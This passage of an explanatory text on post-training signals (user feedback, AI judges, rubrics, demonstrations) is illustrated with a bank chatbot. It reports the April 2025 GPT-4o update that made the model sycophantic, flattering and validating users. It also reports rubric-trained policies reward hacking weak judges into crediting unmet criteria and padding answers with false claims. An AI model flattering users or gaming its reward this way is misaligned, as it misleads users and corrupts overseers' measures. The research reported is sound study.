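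Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that studies like Liu's underrate feedback because model judges can't recognise its benefits. They took 500 difficult prompts with strong answers and had a model plant one of four kinds of error in each answer, such as swapping cause and effect or removing an essential detail. Two models tried to repair the answers, with and without a simulated user comment explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% without the comment and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired under half without it and about 80% with it. A comment saying only that something was wrong raised Gemini's repair rate by about 3 percentage points and Qwen's by about 10.

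Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the repaired answers. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only when given the comment, the better answer was known, but the judge picked it just 55% of the time. The same judge had almost always preferred the original to the damaged version when nothing else differed, so it could detect these errors. It seems to have missed them once the repair attempts also changed the style. If judges miss corrections this often, the 48% in Liu and colleagues' comparison understates the value of the feedback.

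The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, but a complaint counted as resolved if a judge model thought the new answer addressed it, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human and model verdicts on this question also agreed poorly (kappa = 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results can't show that a model would carry the corrections over to new questions, where the WildBench losses appeared.

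The bank's safest use of follow-ups is probably to find and correct specific mistakes. When a customer writes "It's under Security", staff learn of a wrong menu path that will affect every customer, and they can check it in a minute.

### Pointer movement and gaze

Some signals require no deliberate action from users, and a product could record them for every answer someone reads on a computer. Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to question language models about a topic and judge the answers. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the mouse pointer's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. After quality checks, the dataset held 1,336 questions from 59 workers.

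For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. Reward models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the answers came from capable models and seldom contained obvious errors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% using features such as how far down each answer the worker got and how long the pointer stayed on it. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

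The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test questions. With every feature kept, accuracy was 61%.

The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with a version of DPO. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from mouse movement improved the average score by 0.35 over SFT alone, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. Surprisingly, the predictions helped more than the actual choices, which the researchers attribute to the predictions having confidence levels that their version of DPO could use. The workers' choices had none, so the researchers trained on those with a different loss, which may account for part of the advantage.

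Pointer data is also easy to misread. A customer may linger over an answer because she likes it or because she can't follow it. The pointer tracks the eyes well only in longer answers, where readers have to scroll, and phones have no pointer. The workers were also unusual readers, because they had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

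Even a company with hundreds of millions of users can make mistakes when using their ratings. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

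OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

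OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each reward signal, but a hypothetical example shows how changing them can favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.50. If it has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58, even though neither signal has changed.

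OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the signal was misleading. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

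OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A bank customer may click thumbs-up when a chatbot calls his plan to put all his savings into one share bold, then regret the investment a year later. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the user data looks good. Neither statement includes evidence that these measures work, which is understandable so soon after the event. The account of the causes is also the company's own early assessment. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

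### Filtering the signal

Quality filtering has the strongest experimental support of any remedy. In Jin and colleagues' user-based test, the model gained 23.4 points when trained on filtered rewrites and 2.5 when trained on unfiltered ones. But the filter relied on reward models, so a team that copies it still depends on somebody's preference data. The team also needs to check that the reward model works for its subject, as with any public reward model.

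Drawing on many users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users who each contributed a few conversations than from the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. But varied logs from one product aren't necessarily representative of another's. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that beginners could follow, but the bank's customers may well favor the beginner-level answers.

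Some users reward bad behaviour on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. They therefore built their new answers only from negative feedback. This excludes such praise, but users can also complain about a proper refusal.

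Methods that adapt quickly are more exposed to manipulation by users. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their method with simulated users. After only 50 interactions, its answers suited a user's style better than the original model's answers 85% of the time. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. They suggest, but didn't test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up. A bank could also limit how many examples any one customer contributes and keep refusals out of the training data unless an employee has reviewed them.

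Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Intel that turns written corrections into short factual statements or style guidelines, stores them in a database, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt when someone asks a similar question. On 30 questions about recent events, the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The test was small, and the questions were variations on ones that had already received feedback. For the bank, the advantage is that staff can read each correction before it takes effect and delete it when a fee changes.

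### Consent and privacy

Free feedback still requires the user's permission. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Chang and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and consent from each worker, stored no video, and anonymised the data before releasing it. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track pointer or eye movements without asking. A customer who lets a bank store a chat for customer service hasn't necessarily agreed to let it train a model on that chat, let alone on her mouse movements.

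More informative feedback also tends to reveal more about the customer. A thumbs-down on a general answer about card fees reveals little, but her follow-up message may contain her salary or the reason for a missed payment. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations can leak private information. At a bank, the personal summaries that Jin and colleagues build from each user's history would themselves be sensitive records. Removing names and account numbers helps, but a description of an unusual debt can still identify someone.

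Consent also affects who ends up in the data. If customers with money problems are the least willing to share their chats, the bank will have the fewest examples of the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm. It could pay staff or volunteers to act out those conversations, but then it would be buying feedback again.

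## Letting a model judge against written principles and rubrics

When customers won't share their chats and human raters cost too much, a team can have a language model judge its model's answers. People still decide what makes an answer good, but they write the criteria down once, as principles or a rubric. The judge then applies them to every new answer for a small fraction of the price of a human label.

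If the bank's mortgage adviser spends ten minutes comparing two answers to a question, the bank gets one preference pair. In the same time, she could write a rubric listing what a good answer to that question must and must not contain, and a judge model could use it to assess every answer the model gives to that question during training. The rubric also goes out of date more slowly than the pair, because it doesn't depend on answers from an old version of the model.

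### Comparing two answers

The simplest procedure replaces the human rater with a model judge and leaves the rest of RLHF or DPO unchanged. Lee and colleagues at Google tested it in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave the judge instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, and asked it to reason about the answers' quality. Then they took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. This gives a graded label, such as 0.7 to 0.3, which carries more information than a label that only names the better answer.

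Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers therefore had the judge score each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If answer A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its final label is 0.6.

The team then uses the labels to train a reward model to match these probabilities. For DPO, a team can mark the answer with the higher probability as chosen and the other as rejected. UltraFeedback, which several of the DPO and KTO experiments in earlier sections used, is an AI-labeled dataset of this kind. A third option skips the reward model and has the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This keeps the feedback current as the model changes, but the team has to run the judge on every answer.

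The 2023 results made AI feedback look like a full replacement for human labels. Human evaluators compared the trained models' answers, with these win rates:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct 1-to-10 scoring against SFT | 74% | 66% |

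On a separate test of harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve results over human labels alone.

Most people can judge these tasks without training. The best judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. However, the judge was tested only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Agreement fell to 63% with the smallest judge. Lee and colleagues warned that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

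Judges have improved since then. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that models became reliable judges with GPT-4's generation, and he advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. But AI and human feedback seem to differ most when an answer's quality depends on a detail the judge may miss. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro barely beat chance at identifying which repaired answer contained the user's correction.

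### Constitutional AI

A judge model asked only to pick the better answer has to decide what "better" means. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to define it in writing. The researchers wanted a helpful and harmless model without using human labels about harm, so they wrote 16 principles, called a constitution, and trained the model in two stages.

The first stage produces demonstrations. The model answers a harmful request, and a program picks one of the principles at random. The model criticises its answer against that principle and rewrites it. In one example, the revised answer tells a user that breaking into a neighbour's wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. The program can then pick another principle and repeat the process. SFT on the requests and final answers teaches the model to give the revised kind of answer straight away. While producing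 the demonstrations, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse.

The second stage produces preference pairs. A judge model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Its choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Writing sixteen principles takes far less work than collecting thousands of labels, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from a mixture of these and AI preferences. The researchers also didn't compare AI labels with human labels for the same task, which Lee and colleagues did a year later.

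General principles also assume that the judge has the information needed to apply them. For example, "Choose the more accurate answer" doesn't help a judge compare answers about the bank's fees if it has no information about those fees.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric for a single prompt can contain that knowledge. For the customer whose card doesn't work abroad, the bank could write four criteria. The judge decides separately whether an answer meets each one.

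| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer to look for a block on foreign payments | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Tells her to phone the bank if that doesn't work | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives the correct menu, "Security" | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Asks her to type her PIN into the chat | −4 | Triggered | −4 |

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum number of positive points:

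(5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10.

Penalties don't count towards the maximum, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a very bad one can score below zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards a penalty's points to answers that avoid it and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer then gets 7/14, or 0.5. Both formulas rank answers to one prompt in the same order, but their averages across prompts aren't comparable.

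Rubric training usually relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. This happens less often with a rubric than with a single pass-or-fail mark, because two flawed answers seldom have exactly the same flaws.

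### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

Medicine has the best-known set of expert rubrics. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should include and avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points in one conversation for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and an answer in another loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

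In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 as the judge, using 3,000 examples that physicians had also marked. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against each other.

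The judge therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would, though neither level of agreement is high. The check also covered only 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, so it's weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that each apply to only one case.

Specific criteria seem easier to mark consistently than broad ones, so "tells the patient to go to hospital if the fever lasts three days" is a better criterion than "gives safe advice". In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores on case-specific criteria were more reproducible than many general ratings. Ratings of how clearly the system explained information were among the least reliable.

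### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training instead of testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main medical experiment, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 20,000 prompts from reference answers. The best version scored up to 31% higher (relative) on HealthBench than a model trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. A similar science experiment gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

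In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Adding up fixed points worked slightly less well but makes a low score easier to explain.

A smaller experiment compared sources of expertise. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no extra information | 23.9% |
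| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers did about as well as rubrics written by physicians. This could save the bank a lot of work, since its staff already write replies to customers, and a model could turn the best replies into criteria for an expert to check. The bank probably can't save more work by using one list of general criteria for all prompts, because such a list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics in the main experiment.

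The size of the gains is less certain. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may reflect this judge's biases. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics. The gains on multiple-choice questions are smaller but less open to these criticisms.

Later work suggests that rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

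### Finance and law

The closest financial counterpart is from Vanguard, the investment company. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a search query. Experts first graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained why some found better documents than others. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and numbers in the question. Before training, they checked that the judge model's scores matched the experts' grades.

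The reward combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the answer. Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, it improved two measures of how well the top three results answered the question by up to 6% and 6.7%. Scores differed within 44% of GRPO groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn from far more prompts.

The procedure would suit the bank, because it could produce 100 graded examples and one set of criteria can cover a task as narrow as rewriting queries. But the test used Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, so it doesn't show that the rubric captured financial expertise. The search half of the reward also relied on the dataset's known answers, which the bank wouldn't have for most customer questions. The gains came from the combined reward, not the rubric alone.

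Law has expert rubrics too. Benchmarks such as PRBench and ProfBench use them to test professional reasoning in law, finance and other fields. These benchmarks measure how well existing models do, but they don't show that training on legal rubrics produces better legal advice.

### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb, mentioned earlier, is that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased. Noise is random error, as when a tired rater picks the wrong answer, while bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a judge always scores friendly answers a little too high.

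Suppose the bank wants to estimate how much better friendly answers are than plain ones. If each label has bias b and random error with standard deviation s, the average of n independent labels has

mean squared error = b² + s²/n.

Averaging n labels gives a typical error of √(b² + s²/n), where b is the bias the labels share and s is the noise in each label. More labels reduce the error from noise but not the error from bias. Suppose human labels have b = 0 and s = 1, and AI labels have b = 0.3 and s = 0.2. The typical error is then 0.1 with 100 human labels, 0.301 with 100 AI labels, and still 0.3 with a million AI labels. Under these assumptions, 12 human labels give a better estimate than any number of AI labels. Adding other judge models helps only if their biases differ.

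Training can magnify the bias. If friendly answers get 0.3 more reward than they deserve and β is 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy makes them e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as likely relative to plain answers as they should be.

Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* presents the rule as something he has heard in debates, not as a measured result. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence for the part about AI labels. They compared several judges' verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models, on rubrics for 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Agreement with the panel ranged from 62% to 93%. The table shows how often each judge was more lenient or stricter than the panel, as a percentage of all verdicts.

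| Judge | Medicine: too lenient / too strict | Science: too lenient / too strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 / 3.0 | 4.1 / 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 / 3.2 | 5.5 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 / 6.8 | 19.8 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 / 1.0 | 31.0 / 1.5 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly accepted a medical criterion 37 times as often as it wrongly rejected one. Random mistakes would have produced many errors of both kinds, so this judge was biased toward accepting. The stronger judges' errors were much more evenly split, so using a better judge can reduce the bias, but collecting more labels from the same judge can't. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several judgements from one model lowered its agreement with people, although Lambert cites other work in which repeated sampling helped.

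Human labels can be biased too. Users' ratings probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic in 2025, and people can also favour long answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained on human feedback and on AI feedback both wrote longer answers than the SFT model. Both still beat the SFT model after the researchers adjusted for length, but on SHP, another dataset of human preferences, neither was meaningfully better after the adjustment.

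Self-preference is a bias that only AI labels have. Lambert cites research showing that models favour their own answers over those of other models. The bias matters most when a dataset mixes answers from several models, because the judge may prefer the style of a related model. It should matter less when both answers come from the policy, because their styles are similar. In the direct-scoring test on dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and human evaluators still preferred the trained version to the SFT model 66% of the time. A team can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family.

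### When the judge lacks the expertise

AI feedback is most attractive for subjects where human labels are hardest to get, but a judge is often least reliable on those same subjects. A field with few experts and little public text also gives the judge little to learn from. Lambert thinks most teams don't need to train their own judge, but makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information. A bank's internal lending rules would be an example.

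Supporters of rubrics can reply that the experts' criteria supply the knowledge a judge lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a medical prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. A judge relying only on the formula might approve the larger dose, while a judge given the criterion "about 150" only has to check the answer against it.

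Gunjal and colleagues also tested this idea on judges directly. They took answers that practitioners had approved, made a worse copy of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Rubrics helped every judge prefer the approved answer, and helped small judges most. Rubrics based on reference answers worked better than those a model wrote without them.

In training, though, most of the improvement seems to have come from breaking the judgement into specific checks, and less from expertise. Replacing plain ratings with a rubric that a model wrote without expert help raised the HealthBench score by 8.1 points. Using the physicians' rubric added another 2.8, and a reference answer added 3.9.

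That may be because medicine isn't a very hard test of the objection. It has few available raters but an enormous public literature, so a model can write decent criteria by itself. A model asked to write a rubric for the bank's lending rules would have to guess, and expert criteria should matter far more there. The research covered here doesn't include a training experiment on such a subject. (A judge that reads the customer's language poorly has a different problem, which a later section covers.)

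The choice of judge can affect close comparisons between models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, evaluated 11 models with two judges, one aligned with physicians' verdicts and the other a strict GPT-5.1 judge. The results were broadly similar, but some models changed places in the ranking.

The reply to the objection works best for facts that an expert can anticipate. An answer to the customer abroad could meet all the positive criteria but include a made-up £20 fee for lifting the block. Unless the rubric has a criterion about fees, the judge has no basis for deducting points, and only a judge with information about the real fees could detect the mistake.

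### Policies that exploit the rubric

Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more serious because it rewards whatever raises the score. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the panel of three stronger models re-marked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

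| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, at 31.6%. Saving money on the judge can therefore produce a worse model. These results also cast some doubt on the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini throughout.

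Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer merely implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The bank can prevent some of the mistakes with multi-part criteria by splitting a criterion such as "tells her to check for a block and to phone if that fails" into two.

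A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

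The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer has more chances to earn points and loses little for padding or false claims. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Length bias can therefore come from the rubric even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight, 22.5%, on correctness and things to avoid, but comparisons using them showed the same pattern.

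These findings have limits. Models made the comparisons without the rubric, so no physician confirmed that the trained model's answers were worse overall. The researchers trained once per setting and didn't test whether rewriting the rubrics would solve the problem. Still, judges of the same quality reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they saw the rubric, which is a good reason not to trust the rubric score alone.

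The obvious remedy is to write more penalties for false claims, irrelevant material and excessive length, but this may be harder than it sounds. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without model-written criteria about common mistakes, and suspect that a model is bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Experts may best spend their time on this part of the rubric, by reading early answers from the model being trained and adding penalties for the mistakes they find.

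Other remedies change the training or the rubric. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing flawed criteria before training starts. To help a team decide when to stop training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is overfitting to the training judge.

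Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When it stops shrinking, further training is probably no longer helping. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), whereas the weak judge's scores never indicated that training should stop.

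## Learning from demonstrations and automatic checks

Some training methods don't need a person or another model to judge the output. The bank's support staff have already written thousands of replies to customers, and a model can learn by imitating the good ones. If a question has one right answer, such as the monthly payment on a mortgage, a short program can check the model's answer.

### What a few hundred good answers can teach

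*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how far SFT can go without any preference data. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Most came from question-and-answer websites such as Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. On 300 test prompts, human raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The model also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, while simply adding more examples did little.

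In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a smaller set of 500 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 68.6% of comparisons for children but only 46.9% for adults. The original model's answers for adults were probably good enough already, which left less room for improvement.

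Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which style to use. Later work supports only part of this. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 examples were enough to improve style and formatting, but answers that looked right at a glance could still be wrong, and reasoning kept improving with more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters and critics have been arguing about different things because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely.

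SFT is also a poor way to add facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT made it hallucinate more. The bank can expect a few hundred staff replies to teach its tone and the usual order of steps, but it should put the current fees in the prompt.

SFT never shows the model a bad answer. Suppose a staff reply tells the customer to open the app, tap "Security" and lift the block. Training makes this reply more likely and, because probabilities add up to one, makes other replies less likely overall. But the data doesn't show that "tap Cards" is a serious mistake while "press Security" is harmless. The distinction between good and bad answers matters most for safety. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including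 only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

SFT also doesn't show the model its own mistakes. In training, each token follows text that an expert wrote, but in use it follows text that the model wrote. If the model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999^500), and after an error the model must continue from text unlike its training data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the theoretical upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the answer's length. Lambert treats this theory as an analogy for language models, because the theory assumes that each step is either right or wrong.

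### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

A team can fill this gap by using the model's own answers as the bad examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN. It has four steps:

1. Take a model that has been through SFT and have it answer the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. Make preference pairs, with each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.
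3. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, using the model that wrote the rejected answers as the reference model.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The researchers tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 demonstrations. The model's average on a set of public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the same kind of data either didn't improve the scores or lowered them. SPIN did about as well as DPO trained on an additional 62,000 preference pairs, so it can replace preference pairs if a team has plenty of demonstrations, though few teams in a specialist field have 50,000.

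SPIN also becomes unstable as it succeeds. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the loss stays at −log σ(0) = 0.69 whatever the policy does. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, therefore add a third answer from the original model. With y for the demonstration, y′ for the current model's answer and y₀ for the original model's, their loss is

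−log σ(α log π(y|x) − α log π(y′|x)) − w · log σ(α log π(y′|x) − α log π(y₀|x)),

where α and w are settings. The second term still gives the model something to learn when y and y′ are the same. The loss has no reference model, because the researchers found that SPIN could give demonstrations a higher implied reward while leaving them less likely than the model's own answers. With a quarter of the 50,000 demonstrations, this method roughly matched SFT on all of them. *SPACE* (2025) tackles the same instability by training the model to classify answers as real or self-generated, instead of widening the gap between them.

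DITTO is the closest fit for a team with only a handful of examples. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues designed it for fewer than ten demonstrations (*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, 2024). After a short round of SFT, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and DITTO pairs each answer with the prompt's demonstration. Seven demonstrations with ten answers each therefore give 70 new pairs. Later rounds add answers from the updated model. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs rank a demonstration above the current model's answer, 20% rank a demonstration above an earlier version's answer, and 10% rank a later version's answer above an earlier one's. DITTO trains on these pairs with DPO but, unlike SPIN, keeps the reference model fixed. Updating the reference model each round cut the win rate from 70.1% to 45.8%, probably through overfitting.

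Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on seven texts by each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded most like the author. DITTO won 77.1% of its comparisons on average, compared with 65.3% for SFT and 56.8% for SPIN. They also asked 16 people to write four emails each and then compare the methods' outputs without knowing which method produced each. DITTO won 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for SFT and 51.6% for GPT-4 with the same emails in its prompt.

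One of the researchers also labelled 500 preference pairs to see how many it would take to match four demonstrations. Pairs of answers from the original model brought no improvement, because neither answer resembled what the researcher would have written. Even when the answers came from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 pairs weren't quite enough. At Lambert's prices, those pairs would cost $500 to $5,000. However, the test covered only one person's writing style, so it is weak evidence about whether four demonstrations could teach a model to give mortgage advice.

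Models trained with DITTO lost some of their general skills and often replied that they did not know how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues had stored the changes from training in a small add-on to the model, which they could switch off for other tasks to avoid this loss.

All these methods assume that the demonstration is better than the model's answer. That assumption was usually safe in 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model. But a hurried staff reply may now be worse than a strong model's draft, and the method would then train the model to prefer the worse answer. The bank should compare a sample of old replies with the model's drafts before using them.

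PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, doesn't use pairs. It describes each answer by eight features, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers by these features, and its output becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers retrain the classifier as the policy changes. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

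| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| DPO without SFT | Not reported | 46.9% |
| DPO after SFT | Not reported | 82.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| PARED after SFT | 65.5% | 85.8% |

DPO with the demonstrations as chosen answers failed without SFT and added only three points when run after SFT. PARED improved on SFT by more, and the team can inspect which features drive the reward. But the experiment relied heavily on AI, since GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and a model rated two of the features.

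### Pairs built by rule

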